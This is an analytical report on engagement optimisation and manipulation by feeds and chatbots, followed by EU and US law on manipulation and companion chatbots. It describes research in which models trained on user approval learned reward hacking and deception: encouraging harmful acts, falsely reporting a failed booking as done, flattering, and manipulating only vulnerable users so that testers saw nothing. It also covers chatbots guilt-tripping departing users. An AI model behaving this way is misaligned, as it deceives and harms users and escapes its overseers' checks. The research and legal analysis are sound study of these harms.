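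Epstein and colleagues did not test this loop experimentally, and they recorded likes, reposts or replies from only 149 people. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since confirmed the main point. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company knew people who replied angrily were then shown more of it. In July 2026 X began giving predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, which Bier says reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, much of the anger on the platform came from one number in a formula, which the company had set to encourage conversation.

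A feed that makes people angry doesn't necessarily change their opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other side did not change significantly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 9,386 participants feeds with more constructive posts or reliable news, and left the others with their usual feeds. After up to six months, the new feeds had reduced hostility between the parties by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

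One experiment suggests why turning an algorithm off may do so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Those who switched away from it hardly changed. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they could keep following after it was off.

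These experiments also don't measure how ranking affects the people who write the posts. If ranking rewards anger, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrily, and their angry posts will then appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers can't detect this.

Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds increased active time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, though they reduced it slightly on Facebook and Reddit. The X result suggests that companies do not always have to choose between calm users and profitable ones. Picking the posts most likely to get an immediate reaction may be a poor way to keep people reading for longer.

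### Training models on approval

Training a language model on feedback makes it more likely to produce whatever kind of reply was rewarded, whereas a feed can only promote what somebody has already posted.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the reward is a user's thumbs-up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to write more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down, collected new ratings and trained it again, until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings:

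- Users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether they should travel at all.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
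- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

In these experiments the model behaved well in nearly every conversation at first, and the researchers never told it to deceive or flatter anyone, but harmful replies appeared after only a few rounds. Random variation in its replies was enough for the training to work on, as with the ten frightening notifications.

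Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of vulnerable users who rewarded harmful encouragement and others who preferred good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else sensibly. Someone testing the model as an ordinary user would have seen nothing wrong. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

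The researchers made the vulnerable users easy to recognise by hinting in their background descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, but someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months has given it similar information.

Simulated users may also reward things that real people would not, and the researchers concede that the third setting is unrealistic, because its users enjoy the harmful choice and give better ratings afterwards. Still, a milder form of the problem has appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

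Competition between senders can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and trained them towards the versions that the audiences preferred. The models got better at winning, but also less honest:

| What the model competed for | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
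| Customers | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Voters | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Attention | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so disinformation could nearly triple and still be fairly rare. The results also concern falsehood more than emotion, and only the rise in populist rhetoric, which often sets an angry public against an elite, clearly involves emotional appeals. For the screening reminders, this experiment is better evidence that selection would produce C or E than B or D.

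### Goodbyes to companion chatbots

Text F, the chatbot's plea to a user going to bed, is invented, but companion apps send similar messages. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues noticed that people often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app one more chance to keep them talking. HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises an audit and several experiments on how chatbots respond to these goodbyes.

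For the audit, the researchers exchanged a few messages with chatbots on six popular apps and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two people sorted the replies and found six tactics:

- Premature exit: the reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Fear of missing out: it hints at something the user will get by staying.
- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
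- Pressure to respond: it asks questions that the user may feel obliged to answer.
- Ignoring the goodbye: it carries on as if the user had said nothing.
- Restraint: it describes the chatbot as holding the user back, for example by the arm.

Among the five apps that sell companionship, 37.4 per cent of replies to the researchers' goodbyes used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, used none, and including it would lower the overall figure to 31 per cent. Premature exit was the most common tactic, at about a third of the manipulative replies. The count includes some fairly mild remarks, such as "Leaving already?", which friends also say.

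To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants then said goodbye, received either a neutral reply or one that used a tactic, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, attributed to a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

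| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. Hinting at something unsaid worked best, drawing about 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a close relationship.

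People's answers suggested that they stayed out of curiosity when the chatbot hinted at a secret, and out of anger with most of the other tactics, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Guilt explained none of the effect, though people may feel guiltier about leaving a chatbot they have talked to for a year than one they met 15 minutes ago. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the user said again that they were leaving. Many users were polite, and one asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would record all of these conversations as successes, just as X counted angry replies.

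The tactics can drive customers away. As the table shows, restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit, more inclined to warn others about the app, and more likely to think that the company deserved to be sued. These are answers about an imaginary app, so real users might put up with more. But the hint about something unsaid, which kept people longest, had none of these effects to a measurable degree, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

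A company that selected for both long sessions and few cancellations would therefore tend to keep the line that works, "I was about to tell you something" from text F, and drop the one that users and journalists are most likely to object to, "It's so lonely here when you go". HBS AI Institute also reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they sense an intention to manipulate them, so selection should favour pressure that users don't recognise as pressure. The hidden-influence test is therefore more relevant to companion chatbots than its trouble with open guilt trips would suggest.

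However, the study doesn't establish that engagement optimisation produced the pleas. A company might have written them into a character's instructions, or the model might have picked them up from novels and films in which lovers beg each other to stay. Chai complicates the picture further. Its researchers described in 2023 how they used records of users' behaviour to pick replies that lead to longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five companion apps. (The audit reached Chai through a programming interface, whose replies may differ from those in the app.)

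General-purpose models also behave in ways that could keep users attached. In 2025 Esben Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts that test language models for six kinds of dark pattern. One kind is "user retention", which they define as trying to build a friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97 per cent of the conversations testing for it. The researchers wrote the prompts to elicit the behaviour, so it is presumably rarer in ordinary use. But Llama is not a companion app, and its high score suggests that a model can learn this behaviour without any company rewarding long sessions, perhaps through ordinary training on people's ratings.

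### Whether engaging means manipulative

Companies can argue that selecting for engagement is not necessarily manipulative. A restaurant does the same when it keeps the dishes people come back for and drops the ones nobody orders. People open notifications that interest them and talk for hours to chatbots they like, so on this view a long session is a sign that the product is good.

Sometimes this defence is right. Milli and colleagues' participants did like the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, and a user who stays up late with a chatbot because it is funny has no grounds to complain of manipulation. Selection alone also doesn't amount to manipulation under Pepp and colleagues' definition, because it can explain why a message reached the user without showing that the message's influence is bad.

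The usual reply is that using a feed doesn't prove approval of it, and that the test is whether people would endorse their use on reflection. Some evidence suggests they often would not. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that let people reorder their feeds by the values they cared about, and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order.

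Survey answers aren't always a better guide to what people want than their behaviour. Economists have long distrusted them, partly because people say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Reflection also doesn't necessarily make people kinder. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less angry, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

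Endorsing an activity is also different from not being manipulated into it. A woman may regret an evening of detective novels even though no one manipulated her into reading them. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that her friends don't care about her, she may sincerely endorse every hour she spends with it. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting gave a thumbs-up to the replies that harmed them most.

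A better question is whether people would still accept the influence if they knew why they had been sent the message. A patient who learns that her clinic chose its text from a hundred versions because it filled the most appointments may not mind, provided that the figures are true and the test is worth having. She might mind more if she learned that the clinic had left out the false alarms because fewer patients responded when it mentioned them. A user who stays only because her chatbot says it has something to tell her loses that reason if she learns that it had nothing to tell her and that the line is used because it delays people by a minute or so.

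## General legal bans on manipulation and the limits set by free speech

The EU's blacklist for traders names particular tactics, such as false deadlines, but not a chatbot's plea to a departing user. A general ban on manipulation could cover such a plea without listing it. The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act contain general bans, and its consumer law has broad tests that serve a similar purpose. The United States bans unfair and deceptive business practices but not manipulation as such, and its constitution protects much speech that appeals to people's feelings.

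### The ban in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act makes it illegal to supply or use an AI system that meets all four of these conditions:

1. Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond people's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Purpose or effect: the technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. Impaired decision: it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she would not otherwise have decided.
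4. Significant harm: this causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define "manipulative". Most of the detail comes from the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*. According to the Commission, manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence. They are often hidden, but the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. It could therefore apply to an AI system that used an open guilt trip like the one by Janice's father, even though the hidden-influence test doesn't count his as manipulation.

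The Commission reads "purposefully" loosely, so a system can meet the first condition even if nobody meant it to manipulate. It may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earned it better ratings, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took proper precautions. It is also lenient about facts that a model makes up by accident, but less so in sensitive fields such as health, so a clinic couldn't easily excuse text C's false one-in-five risk as an accidental error by its model.

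To decide whether a technique impairs decisions, authorities normally consider its effect on an average member of the group it targets. When a system tailors its messages, they may instead consider its effect on a particular person, such as a user who has told a chatbot about her panic attacks.

The Commission contrasts this with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to "reason and emotions" as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Text B, the accurate and vivid reminder, should count as lawful persuasion, though its failure to mention false alarms is a weakness. The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion benefits both sides. This distinction doesn't work well for the reminders, because C may save its reader's life, and an honest advertisement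 may persuade her to buy something she soon regrets.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but the system doesn't have to impair their ability to make an informed decision, which may already be reduced. The Commission's examples include a system that imitates human emotions and so fosters an unhealthy attachment in children. The Commission excludes loneliness from the list of vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, so a company that exploits adults' loneliness would have to be challenged under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

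Both bans have applied since February 2025. National authorities enforce them and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced a penalty under either ban by early December 2026. The Commission has separate powers over the companies that make general-purpose models. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, and that the new rules cover "harmful manipulation" as one of the systemic risks.

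### What the harm threshold lets through

The fourth condition excludes most emotional pressure. In the experiment on companion chatbots, even the most effective plea delayed people by less than a minute and a half on average, compared with a neutral reply. If a million users each lose a minute, they lose almost two years in total, but no single user has suffered anything a regulator would call significant. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be material and significant.

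Repetition could change the result, because the Commission treats brief and reversible effects as less serious unless they happen often, and it allows for cumulative effects. If the chatbot keeps a user up until two every morning, she might lose her health or her job. One of the Commission's examples of possible significant harm is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. But in another example, the Commission considers a companion app lawful under Article 5 because it uses emotional design to make users "more engaged" without making serious harm likely. A regulator would need evidence about what happened to users, not only a transcript full of pleas.

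Pressure that does people good is even less likely to meet the threshold. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and places it outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. By that reasoning, C probably falls outside the ban too, since the test prevents more deaths than it causes needless operations.

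This is hard to reconcile with the ban's stated purpose of protecting people's autonomy and dignity. Someone who takes a test because of a false number has suffered what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, even if the test does her good. The Commission can answer that it wants a narrow reading because Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, and that other laws still apply to lesser wrongs.

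Lawmakers can omit a harm threshold when they define the forbidden practice precisely. On 2 December 2026, a new ban in Article 5 took effect on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The wording Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* doesn't require proof of significant harm. Dropping the threshold from a ban on anything "manipulative" would be much riskier, because it might outlaw a good deal of ordinary advertising.

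### Manipulative interfaces and aggressive selling

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has no harm threshold. It forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). *DSA Recital 67* covers practices that do this "on purpose or in effect", so a regulator need not prove intent.

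However, the article applies only to online platforms, services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish content for their users. This excludes a clinic's own website. A companion app might be covered if its users can publish characters for others to talk to, but it is less clear that a sentence in a private chat is part of the "interface". Small companies are exempt.

Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices "covered" by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by data protection law, and lawyers disagree about what this means. If the directive covers everything a trader does to sell to consumers, Article 25 hardly protects consumers. If it covers only what it forbids, Article 25 can apply to practices the directive allows, though examples are hard to think of. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its use of a blue tick that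 suggested X had checked who the account holder was, when anyone could buy one. Because the tick was a false signal, the decision offers little guidance on emotional pressure.

The directive's general tests matter more for the six texts. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive* explains that the rules on misleading practices protect the basis of a consumer's choice, while those on aggressive practices protect her freedom to choose. Texts C and E are misleading, while D and F may count as aggressive because they put pressure on the reader.

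Under Article 8, as given in Better Regulation's *Article 8 Aggressive commercial practices*, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence and is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and so cause her to make a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of the telephone company Orange Polska, whose couriers waited while customers read and signed their contracts. The judges held that waiting was not aggressive in itself, but said it could become so if, for example, the courier told the customer that he might get a bad evaluation from his employer unless she signed.

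That example is close to F, since the courier and the chatbot both make the customer responsible for what happens to them if she refuses. A court might also find that a company has power over someone who has confided in its chatbot for months. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, so her staying could count even though she buys nothing. A case against F is therefore possible without proof of significant harm, though nobody seems to have tested it. The case against D is weaker because a single insulting text probably leaves the average reader free to ignore it, though one every morning for a month might not.

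### Unfairness and deception in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

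The unfairness test is a poor fit for emotional pressure. The FTC wrote in a 1980 policy statement that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and that it would not ban an advertisement merely for offending people's tastes. It did mention undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients, but that example involves a lie and a large loss of money as well as fear.

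D would probably be legal under this test because, at worst, it upsets most readers for a morning. For F, the FTC might do better to allege deception. The company could then offer the awkward defence that no reasonable adult believes a chatbot gets lonely. The other half of the message, "I was about to tell you something", is easier to challenge because a reasonable user could well believe it. The FTC would still have to show that this claim mattered to a consumer's choice about the product.

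### Senders who sell nothing

Consumer law binds traders, and most governments, political parties and campaign groups are not traders when they try to persuade people. The FTC has no authority over government agencies and little over genuine non-profit organisations. A party could therefore send voters a message as harsh as D or as misleading as C without breaking the consumer rules. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires disclosure, and advertisers must get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online. It doesn't limit how frightening an advertisement may be.

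The AI Act does cover these senders, because it applies to anyone who uses an AI system professionally, though each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. But the harm threshold again limits the ban. The Commission interprets harm mainly as physical, psychological or financial, and a voter whom a chatbot shames into supporting a party has usually suffered none of these. The Act also covers only AI systems, so it would not apply if the party paid a human copywriter to write the same words.

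Some of this gap is deliberate. A government that could punish manipulative politics would be tempted to use that power against its opponents. In the United States, the Constitution largely rules out such a law, and the leading case on the use of shame shows why. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand racial equality. Volunteers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers who broke the boycott. Organisers read the names aloud at meetings and printed them in a local paper. The merchants sued, and a Mississippi court awarded them more than a million dollars.

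In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that speech does not lose its protection "simply because it may embarrass others or coerce them into action". The merchants could recover losses caused by violence or threats of it, but not those caused by speech and peaceful pressure. The letters that told Michigan households which neighbours had voted used much the same method, and a state would find it very hard to ban them.

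The Court has also protected some speech that causes severe distress, and even some lies. In 2011 it ruled that a church whose members had picketed near a soldier's funeral did not have to pay damages to his father, and in 2012 it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. A campaign group that used C's false figure to urge people to get tested would therefore be hard to punish, unless it was also using the figure to obtain money. Sellers have less protection, and misleading advertising has none. In 1976 the Court justified treating advertising differently on the grounds that sellers can easily check claims about their own products and that the profit motive makes them less likely to be scared into silence.

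### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

These cases concern what people said. The first prominent ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, alleging that its chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), her claims included product liability and wrongful death, and the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss them partly on free-speech grounds.

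On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to Legal Newsline, she said the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model are speech. The ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and that she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. She also dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

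The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, complains in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge's analysis was cursory and that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may output. He has a point, because if chatbots' words had no protection at all, a state could order them never to criticise its governor, and people who use them to learn about politics would be worse off.

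The protection the boycotters got may not extend to every sentence a chatbot produces. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it chooses posts by its own standards, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. If the plea is in the product only because it lengthens sessions, it expresses nobody's opinion, and F resembles such a feed. A court that treated the plea as speech could still punish fraud, as it can when a person commits it.

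The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question, and none seems to have resolved it since. A widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. In October 2026, she urged a federal court to reject the company's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use that complaint as a model, whether or not it succeeds.

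### The six texts under each law

The table assumes that a private clinic uses an AI system to send A to E and charges for its test, and that the company behind a companion app is responsible for F. The last column shows how far the First Amendment would protect the same words if an American sender with nothing to sell used them.

| Text | AI Act, Article 5 | Digital Services Act, Article 25 | EU consumer law | FTC Act | First Amendment, if nothing is for sale |
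|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain facts | Lawful | Doesn't apply | Lawful, unless leaving out false alarms misleads | Lawful, unless leaving out false alarms misleads | Protected |
| B: vivid and true | Probably lawful persuasion | Doesn't apply | Probably lawful, unless leaving out false alarms misleads | Probably lawful, unless leaving out false alarms misleads | Protected |
| C: false risk | Deceptive, but significant harm unlikely | Doesn't apply | Illegal | Illegal | Hard to punish without fraud |
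| D: shame | Perhaps manipulative, but significant harm unlikely | Doesn't apply | Probably lawful if sent once | Probably lawful | Protected |
| E: false deadline | Deceptive, but significant harm unlikely | Doesn't apply | Illegal | Illegal | Hard to punish without fraud |
| F: plea at parting | Illegal only if serious harm is likely | Perhaps, if the app is a platform and consumer law doesn't cover the plea | Arguably aggressive | Deceptive if it misleads reasonable users about something that matters to their choice | Unsettled for chatbots |

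The ban written specifically for AI covers the fewest cases in this table. The older consumer laws prohibit both lies when a business tells them, but neither law clearly prohibits D or F.

### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein proposes to address this kind of gap with a new right not to be manipulated. *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) gives two grounds for it. The Kantian ground is that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. The welfare ground is that manipulation replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider who usually knows less about that life. In a 2025 Guardian article, *Why we need a right not to be manipulated*, Sunstein places this right alongside the rights against fraud and deception that many countries already recognise.

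Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, is more cautious about turning this moral right into a legal one. He warns that such a law could easily be too vague or too broad, and suggests starting with a ban on the most egregious practices.

Vagueness matters because people who can't tell where the line is stay well away from it. If a law simply forbade manipulation, a famine charity's lawyer couldn't say for certain whether a photograph of a hungry child was legal, and a small charity might drop the photograph rather than risk a lawsuit. AI companies would have a similar incentive, since a company whose model refused to write anything moving would be safe from prosecution. But that model would also refuse to write B.

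The reply is that the law need only reach clear cases. Fraud and harassment also have unclear boundaries, yet courts convict people of both. A legislature could also limit the ban to businesses, as EU consumer law does, and exempt charities and political parties. But the clearest cases are mostly lies like C and E, which are already illegal when a business tells them, so a right limited to clear cases would change little for those two texts. D is a poor candidate for a ban because philosophers disagree about whether it is manipulation, and because a ban on shaming people would threaten campaigners like those in Claiborne County.

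F is a better candidate for a ban. If the company kept the plea because it works, it is at least partly objectionable under nearly every account of manipulation. Banning companion chatbots from inventing reasons for a departing user to stay would be specific enough for a company to follow and wouldn't affect the charity's photograph.

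## Laws on companion chatbots, deceptive interfaces and addictive design

Some legislatures now regulate how a product behaves rather than its individual messages. Under such a law, a court only has to establish that the company supplied a chatbot that pleads with users, not that a particular plea manipulated a particular user. Legislators have to define the feature carefully, because a ban that covers text F should not also cover a bedtime story about a lonely robot.

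### Companion chatbots in twelve American states

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. As Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, all twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing users to help.

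Ten of the laws, all except those of Rhode Island and New York, add protections for minors. New York has since adopted a second law. The protections generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, against points or rewards that keep a child chatting, and against emotional manipulation and dependence, such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help. A plea like F, sent to a fifteen-year-old, is emotional manipulation in the ordinary sense, so several of these laws could cover it, depending on their exact wording. The laws give adults much less protection, mostly requiring disclosure and a crisis procedure, though several also forbid chatbots to pose as therapists.

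Connecticut has an unusually strict rule that bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is *capable of* certain harmful interactions. This standard is hard to meet because a language model can, on rare occasions, produce almost anything. A duty to take reasonable measures is easier to meet, but it leaves more room to argue about what was reasonable.

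### California's SB 243

California's law has applied since January 2026. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature (2025) described the bill as an attempt to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". The text of the law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains surprisingly little about emotional manipulation. Its main duties are these:

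- If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the company must state clearly that it is not.
- The company may not let the chatbot talk to users at all unless it maintains a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which it must publish.
- If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI system. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
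- It must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from sending known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

None of these rules forbids a chatbot from saying that it is lonely or pleading with a user who wants to leave. Disclosing that the chatbot is software doesn't help much, because a woman who has chosen a companion app already knows this, and a plea to stay may still make her hesitate. A boy who tries to log off after twenty minutes will see the plea long before the break reminder.

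### New York's two laws

New York's first law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). Companies that break it can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Like SB 243, it does not restrict the chatbot's emotional language.

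The second law, S9051B, deals with that language directly, but only for people under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It takes effect 180 days after becoming law, as Hoodline (2026) reports, which puts the date in late April 2027. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, lists the outputs that the bill banned for minors when both houses passed it. A chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, or deceive a minor about the fact that it isn't sentient;
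- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the minor, or authority over them;
- frame what it writes as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal;
- flatter the minor.

The bill also bars chatbots from encouraging minors to keep conversations secret or avoid trusted adults, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and users can sue.

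"It's so lonely here when you go" breaks this law in at least two ways, because it is an emotional appeal and implies that the chatbot has feelings. The other half of F, "I was about to tell you something", is harder to classify. It expresses no emotion, so a company could keep using this kind of hint, which was the most effective in the farewell study, and argue that it had complied. The attorney general could answer that a chatbot that claims to have something to tell the user is posing as a person.

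| | California's SB 243 | New York's first law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | All users, with extra duties to known minors | All users | Under-18s |
| Simulated emotion | Not restricted | Not restricted | Banned if it implies sentience or makes an emotional appeal |
| Guilt at parting | Not restricted | Not restricted | Banned as an emotional appeal |
| Reminders | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human | The first law's reminders still apply |

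S9051B may not survive in court. It forbids particular content, and American judges distrust such laws even when they are meant to protect children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. New York can argue that game designers express ideas through their games, whereas a chatbot that says it will miss a child is making a false statement about a product. The courts have not yet decided how far a chatbot's words count as speech.

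### General assistants

People also confide in general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that are not sold as companions. Whether the laws cover these assistants depends on each law's definitions. SB 243 applies to any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. An assistant that remembers what a user said about her divorce can probably do that. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so an assistant that people use for both work and emotional support seems to be covered. Bass, Berry & Sims, another law firm, warns that the law may affect chatbots not designed for purely social use. Tobey and colleagues report that five other states go further and cover any bot that simulates human conversation, though with exceptions for business uses.

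New York's bill shows the risk of a broad definition. The version introduced in January, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covered any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its answers to the user. It would have forbidden such a system to call itself "I" when talking to a minor, or to use personal information the minor had given it more than twelve hours earlier. An AI tutor, for example, could not have adapted a lesson for a pupil who had said a week earlier that fractions made them anxious. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State complained in May that the draft would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

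The legislature amended the bill before passing it, but the final version may still cover homework assistants, because it applies to "AI companions" that give ongoing, adaptive responses. If it does, "I think your second argument is stronger" might count as a forbidden personal opinion. The company could change this to "Your second argument is stronger because it has evidence", which is better teaching anyway. The rule against flattery wouldn't harm homework assistants either.

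If the law covered only products advertised as companions, a company could avoid it by calling its companion an assistant. A narrow ban on particular behaviour, such as a chatbot saying that it is lonely, can safely apply to every chatbot, because products like spreadsheet assistants don't need to behave that way. The definition of a companion chatbot matters more when the law forbids a wider range of behaviour.

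### Checking ages

Chatbots can't see their users, which complicates any law that protects only minors. SB 243's extra duties apply when a company *knows* that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks users their age has fewer duties than one that does. Most of the state laws also cover companies that have reason to know, which makes it harder to avoid the duties by not asking.

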